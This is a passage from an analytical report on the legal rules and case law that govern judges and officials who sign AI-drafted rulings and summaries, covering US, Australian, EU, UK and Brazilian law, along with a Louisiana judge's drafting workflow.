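There seems to be no dependable count for 2026 of the judges and officials who have signed decisions with invented citations. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Senator Grassley that it knew only "anecdotally" of disciplinary action over suspected AI use in court filings and did not track it nationally. That answer concerned lawyers and people representing themselves. Errors in judges' own orders are probably harder to count, since a judge can withdraw a flawed order without explaining what caused the error.

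A database built from published decisions would miss many incidents because official explanations may not mention AI. When Neals withdrew the CorMedix opinion, he wrote on the docket that it had been "entered in error", and Wingate described the errors in his order as "clerical". Neither explanation would have led someone searching court records for AI errors that month to the order. Both judges confirmed the use of AI only after a senator wrote to them. The Indian tax department says it corrected the KMG Wires references before the court ruled, so that error might also have gone unnoticed if the company had not sued.

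Anyone compiling such a database would also have to decide how to handle accusations. In a 2026 appeal before the Delhi High Court, the operator of the airline Akasa Air argues that a trial judge used AI to write a judgment against it in a dispute over 640 tickets. Its evidence is that the judgment contains legal propositions that don't exist. The airline may be right, but a lawyer who has lost a case has a reason to make this claim, and judges can misstate the law without using AI.

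Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate, because a rate also requires the number of decisions that officials wrote with AI. A court system could estimate how common invented citations are by having software look up every citation in a random sample of 2,000 decisions. If the software found no invented citations, the true share of decisions containing them would very probably be below about 0.15% (3 divided by 2,000, a standard approximation for the upper end of a 95% interval). In a system that issues 100,000 decisions a year, that could still mean up to 150 decisions with invented citations.

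Checking the same sample for omitted facts would take far more work. Law students in the Los Angeles debt audit needed about 14 minutes to check a file against a list of legal requirements. At that speed, one reader would need about 470 hours for 2,000 files.

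## What laws and court rules ask of the person who signs

Judges and officials have long signed drafts written by their staff. Courts set the conditions for doing so decades before Judge Wingate's clerk used Perplexity, and those conditions still apply when a model writes the draft.

### Signing what a subordinate wrote

In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture capped agents' fees for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents sued, alleging that he had signed the order without reading the evidence or their arguments and had relied on what his staff told him. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the order could not stand if the allegation was true. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," meaning that the decider must consider the evidence, though subordinates could sift and analyse it first.

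The case returned to the Court several times. The Secretary testified that he had read the written arguments, talked to his officials and read parts of a transcript of about 10,000 pages. In 1938 the Court cancelled the order for a different reason. He had adopted findings drafted by the government's advocates, and the agents never had a chance to see and answer them. Then, in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court ruled that nobody should have questioned him about how much of the record he had studied, just as nobody may question a judge about that. A 1971 ruling allows such questions only with strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour.

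An American official who decides after a formal hearing must consider the evidence, but the person who loses can rarely ask whether the official did. Software logs might make this easier to ask, because a record that a referee opened a draft at 10:02 and signed it at 10:09 is a document rather than testimony about his thinking. A court might still refuse to look at it.

Australia's High Court dealt with a faulty summary in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986). A commissioner had recommended granting land in the Northern Territory to its traditional Aboriginal owners without realising how much of a uranium deposit lay inside it. Peko-Wallsend, a mining company with an interest in the deposit, wrote to the government to correct the mistake. The department's brief to the minister who made the decision left out the correction, and the court held his decision invalid.

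Chief Justice Harry Gibbs accepted that a minister cannot read every paper and may rely on a departmental summary that leaves out trivial facts. But if the summary omits a material fact that the minister is bound to consider, and he relies on it entirely, he has not considered that fact and has not decided lawfully, even if the department did not mean to mislead him. The English Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in a 2005 case about a herbal remedy, refusing to treat a minister as knowing whatever his officials knew. By that reasoning, an official does not know what is on page 31 of the bakery file just because a model has processed the file.

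The bakery worker could use this argument if her referee had relied on a summary that left out the text message. It might not succeed, because the rule covers matters that the law requires the decider to consider, and a court might not treat every piece of evidence as such a matter.

In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), Australia's Full Federal Court considered a minister's decisions to cancel two men's visas. The evidence showed that he had spent at most 43 minutes on both cases, which the court held was too short for the "active intellectual process" that the law required. In *Plaintiff M1/2021* (2022), the High Court warned that judges should not use such phrases to review whether a decision was a good one. How much attention the law requires depends on what the person affected has put forward.

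Under these cases, the decider must have been told what mattered and must have considered it. A referee could fail the first test even after spending all afternoon on a drafted ruling, if the draft left out the text message and the referee never opened the file. Signing a flawless draft after ten seconds could fail the second.

Both tests depend on someone finding the fault and going to court. Peko-Wallsend knew that it had written to the government, so it could tell that the brief was incomplete. An asylum claimant in Britain cannot check the summary for omissions, because the Home Office doesn't show it to claimants.

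### When the machine's suggestion is the decision

European data protection law addresses a different concern, that no person made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent and laws that authorise such decisions, all with safeguards for the person. Under European regulators' guidelines, a human signature alone does not take a decision outside this rule. The human must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data.

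The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that lenders almost always refused loans to people with poor scores.

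A draft denial is closer to a decision than a score is, because it already contains the result and the reasons. If officials at a European benefits office signed nearly every draft, a claimant could argue that they drew strongly on the drafts and that the model therefore made the decision. However, a high rate of agreement is weaker evidence here than it was for SCHUFA, because officials may be agreeing with drafts that are right. The claimant would have a stronger case with evidence that officials also sign most of the wrong drafts, but no office seems to publish such evidence.

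The SCHUFA ruling would be harder to apply to a case summary that proposes no result. The summary might still determine the outcome by leaving out the decisive fact, but the official would have no recommendation to draw on. No reported judgment seems to have applied the ruling to either kind of draft.

If a court found that the draft was the decision, the office could still use the tool if a law authorised it. The office would have to let the claimant state her case, contest the result and have a person review it. In a 2025 case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data.

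Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't specify how much involvement is meaningful, but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can add detail by regulation. The Act also relaxed the old restriction, so organisations can now automate most decisions if they inform people and offer them human review. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions.

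The hypothetical teacher's asylum claim involves his political opinions, so the stricter limits would apply if no human was meaningfully involved. But a Home Office caseworker who reads a summary, weighs the claim and writes the reasons is meaningfully involved on almost any reading of the Act. The teacher's complaint is about what the caseworker knew, while the test is who took the decision, so the older case law on summaries would help him more.

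### The EU's line between preparing and proposing

The EU's AI Act regulates the tool before anyone relies on it. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including public benefits, law enforcement, asylum and the courts, and the makers and users of tools for these uses must meet extra requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a tool's classification depends on the purpose its maker intends, so adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification.

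Article 6(3) of the Act exempts tools on the list that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a person has already finished, check for patterns in past decisions, or do preparatory tasks. The maker judges for itself whether an exemption applies, but none applies if the tool profiles people. According to the European Commission, a tool that gives a specific recommendation on a case is not preparatory, and a maker can't gain an exemption by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. The table lists some of the Commission's examples, including those on its page *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

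| What the tool does | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Answers an official's legal questions about one person's benefit claim | High-risk |
| Summarises a conversation with a benefits applicant, if the official was present and can check it | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports for a benefits decision, if the official must review the relevant information in them | Exempt |
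| Transcribes an asylum interview or summarises it neutrally | Exempt |
| Summarises an asylum interview and assesses credibility or links the statements to the law | High-risk |
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Improves the style of a judgment the judge has written | Exempt |
| Compares a judge's own draft with the file and lists facts the draft doesn't address | Exempt |
| Transcribes a court hearing | Not on the list at all |

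Nevada's appeals tool would clearly be high-risk in the EU. So would software like Shenzhen's, which writes reasons after the judge has chosen the result. The exemption for software that only improves a finished decision would not apply, because the Commission's asylum examples rule it out for tools that formulate grounds nobody had stated, as Shenzhen's software is meant to do.

AI tools that help examine asylum claims are high-risk by default, but a tool that writes neutral summaries would count as preparatory, so the Home Office's summaries might not be classed as high-risk. The European Commission describes a neutral summary as one that adds nothing to the applicant's statements, doesn't judge credibility and doesn't suggest an outcome. Most of Gemma's summaries in Rickman's study would probably pass a similar test, even though they described women's needs more vaguely than men's.

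A summary of the teacher's interview that mentions both dates but omits question 97 would look neutral too. The exemption is meant for tools that have no impact on the substance of a decision, and that omission could decide the case. For medical reports, the Commission's condition is that the official must review the relevant information in the originals. Officials would catch the problem if they did this every time, but they would have to do much of the reading the tool is supposed to save.

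There is still a reasonable case for the exemption. If every summariser were classed as high-risk, a small council might have to complete a lot of paperwork to use a tool that is more reliable than a tired official skimming 300 pages. But the draft could require makers to test neutrality before claiming the exemption, for example by swapping the person's gender, as Rickman did.

The Commission's exemption for checking a judge's own draft against the file is good because it leaves the result and the reasons to the judge and uses the model to look for omissions, which people find hard to notice.

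### Oversight and automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk tools to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the tool's limits and to disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a tool's output, particularly when the tool gives recommendations to the people making a decision.

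Awareness may not be enough for overseers to catch errors. Telling people to look for them helped in the police-report experiment by Spearing and colleagues, but paying people for accuracy made no difference in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. The Act requires makers to declare how accurate a tool is, but not to measure how many of its errors overseers catch, so a tool could meet the requirement even if its users sign two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

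The Act requires offices that use these tools to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk tool helps make a decision about them. Someone harmed by such a decision can also ask the office to explain the tool's role in it. A bakery worker in the EU could learn that a model had proposed the denial, while one in the United States might never find out.

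None of these duties applies yet to the tools described here. The rules for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. They now start on 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. Tools already in use get a grace period unless their design changes significantly. The European Commission gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for tools meant for public authorities, in a draft written before the amendments were final.

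An agency that starts using a drafting tool in 2026 could therefore have almost four years before these requirements apply, though the GDPR applies in the meantime. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, but it doesn't seem to have adopted a final version. Even the final version won't bind anyone, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

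### Brazil's courts under one resolution

Brazil has a rule in force for court drafting tools, which its courts use on a large scale. The National Justice Council (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), which is unrelated to Pakistan's chatbot, describes it as a risk-based scheme similar to the EU's. The resolution bans some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and requires safeguards for others. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who served on the group the council set up to regulate generative AI.

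Brazil and the EU classify drafting tools differently. Brazil treats a tool that writes supporting text for a ruling as low-risk if the judge gives the instructions and supervises the final version. Its high-risk category covers tools that, for example, draw conclusions about how the law applies to the facts of a case. In the EU, a tool that drafts the reasoning of a judgment is high-risk however closely the judge instructs it.

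Brazil's approach depends on judges giving the model specific instructions. A judge who tells it to "reject the claim because the debtor proved payment on 4 March" has made the decision, while the instruction to "draft a ruling" leaves nearly everything to the model. The tool's risk rating is the same in both cases.

The 2025 count in the CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* found 157 AI projects in 43 courts, and 82 of the projects were generative. Sixty-nine projects summarised documents and 56 drafted text such as rulings, though courts could list several tasks for each project. Courts already had 92 of the projects in regular use. The summary states that all 157 began in 2024 or 2025, but the yearly figures add up to 128.

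The courts reported that they had rated 108 projects low-risk and 6 high-risk, and had not yet assessed 40. Even if all six high-risk projects draft text, at least 50 of the 56 drafting tools have a lower rating or none. Courts described 56 projects as fully compliant with the resolution and had not checked whether another 61 complied. Only 13 projects had public reports on their performance.

The resolution lets judges choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped write it. But the court's internal system must record the use automatically, so that the court can monitor it and, if necessary, audit it. The CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) surveyed 51 courts in November 2025, eight months after the council adopted the rule. Of these, 16 had such a record, 13 had none, 4 were building one, and 18 said the question didn't apply to them. So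 about half of the courts that needed the record had it.

A court's log also can't record what judges and staff do elsewhere. Twelve of the 51 courts said their AI licences were mainly personal accounts, half of them free, and 45% of courts had no formal guidance on personal use.

*O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (Maranhão, 2024), the council's earlier survey of judges and staff, suggests that much of this use was hidden. About half of the respondents had tried generative AI, though not necessarily for work, and most of those who used it did so rarely. Most did not tell their colleagues or superiors. Maranhão links this partly to doubts about whether using the tools was lawful and ethical, and recommends that courts provide official ones. A judge who doesn't know that an assistant used a chatbot has no reason to check the draft for a chatbot's mistakes.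 This is roughly what happened in Judge Neals's office, despite a ban.

Brazil's Supreme Court introduced a tool called MARIA in December 2024. It writes the headnote that summarises a justice's finished opinion, drafts the report that sets out a case's history in certain appeals, and makes a first analysis of some complaints. The justice who wrote the opinion can easily check the headnote, since it comes after the decision. The report is riskier because a justice may read it before deciding and could overlook a fact it omits. The National Justice Council has no authority over the Supreme Court, so its rule for other courts' drafting tools does not cover MARIA, the country's most prominent one.

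### A judge who reads first

Schlegel (2025), in *AI in Chambers*, proposes an order of work that would make it easier to check such a report. Scott Schlegel is an appeal judge in Louisiana, and the guide describes his own evolving practice. It has no official force. He divides the work on a case into phases:

1. The judge reads the briefs and the record without AI, does some legal research, works out the direction of the analysis and decides whether AI suits the case.
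2. The model writes a neutral memo on the facts, the arguments and the history of the case, with no legal conclusions.
3. The judge tests the model's understanding, for example by asking for the strongest argument for the lower court's ruling and then for the best counterargument.
4. Staff record the model's mistakes, including factual claims that the record doesn't support.
5. Once the judge has settled on a position, the model drafts a ruling with that result and the judge's reasons.
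6. The judge and the model revise the draft, and the model checks it for errors.
7. A person checks every citation and every factual statement against the record.

The numbering here is condensed, because Schlegel lists ten phases, including a monthly review of results and a library of useful prompts.

Under this plan, the judge knows the file before reading the memo that summarises it, so the memo serves as a reminder. In the bakery case, a judge who had seen the text message would notice that the memo left it out. Schlegel also suggests asking the model which facts each side emphasises and the other ignores. This is a sensible way to look for omissions, and a referee who asked might find the text message in the answer.

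The plan has weaknesses. The judge clarifies a direction in the first phase but doesn't settle on a position until just before the first draft, so the memo and the model's arguments can still influence the result. Recording the judge's provisional result before the memo, as suggested for Nevada's referees, would show whether they did. In the last check, a person looks for statements that the record doesn't support and confirms that the ruling addresses every alleged error, but could still miss an omitted fact. In the drafting phase, the model writes the prose for a view the judge already holds, which Liu and Li warned could entrench a judge's mistakes. Asking for the best counterargument beforehand should reduce that risk, though no published trial seems to have tested the plan on judges.

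Schlegel's plan also saves less time than a tool that lets judges skip the file. The research attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes for a 55-page request for default judgment. At 300 words a page, reading the whole file would take over an hour. Schlegel wrote mainly about appeals, especially rulings on limited filings, and he warns that ordinary commercial tools may handle large records poorly. His plan suits a judge who has time to read and wants help with writing, but it doesn't solve the problem for an office that bought the tool because nobody has time to read.

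### Reading time, drafts, disclosure and audits

| Rule | Minimum reading time | Must the draft survive? | Must the person know about the AI? | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian case law | None, but too little time can make a decision invalid | No | No | Only if the person sues |
| GDPR Article 22 | None | No | Yes, if the decision counts as automated | The person can contest it |
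| UK 2025 Act | None | No | Yes, if no human was meaningfully involved | The person can contest it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk tools | None | Logs for six months, not necessarily the text | Yes | The maker monitors the tool |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | None | A record that AI was used | Judge's choice | Monitoring and possible audit |
| Schlegel's guide | None, but the judge reads first | No | No | Monthly review by the judge's office |

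Neither these rules nor the American state laws on insurance denials set a minimum reading time. A fixed minimum would be crude, because a referee who heard the bakery worker testify needs less time than a doctor who has never met the patient, and anyone could leave a file open without reading it. A better rule might require the software to log the time and an auditor to look into the quickest decisions. An auditor would have noticed Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim immediately.

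California's law on police reports goes further than any of these by requiring agencies to keep the first draft. An auditor can tell from Brazil's log that a judge used AI, but not whether the judge corrected anything. The EU's logs might have the same gap, because the AI Act requires logs of events but doesn't specify that they must include the text.

Whether an office must disclose an AI draft depends heavily on the rule's threshold. The GDPR and the UK Act require disclosure only for decisions that count as automated, so an office that can point to a human reviewer may not have to tell anyone about the draft. The Los Angeles court's policy exempts any ruling that AI did not write entirely. The AI Act has a lower threshold, because it covers high-risk tools that merely assist a decision. But if a tool's maker successfully claims the exemption for a neutral summary, the duty to tell the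 person about it also disappears. As in the older cases, the claimant would then have to discover that the text message was omitted, without knowing that a summary exists.
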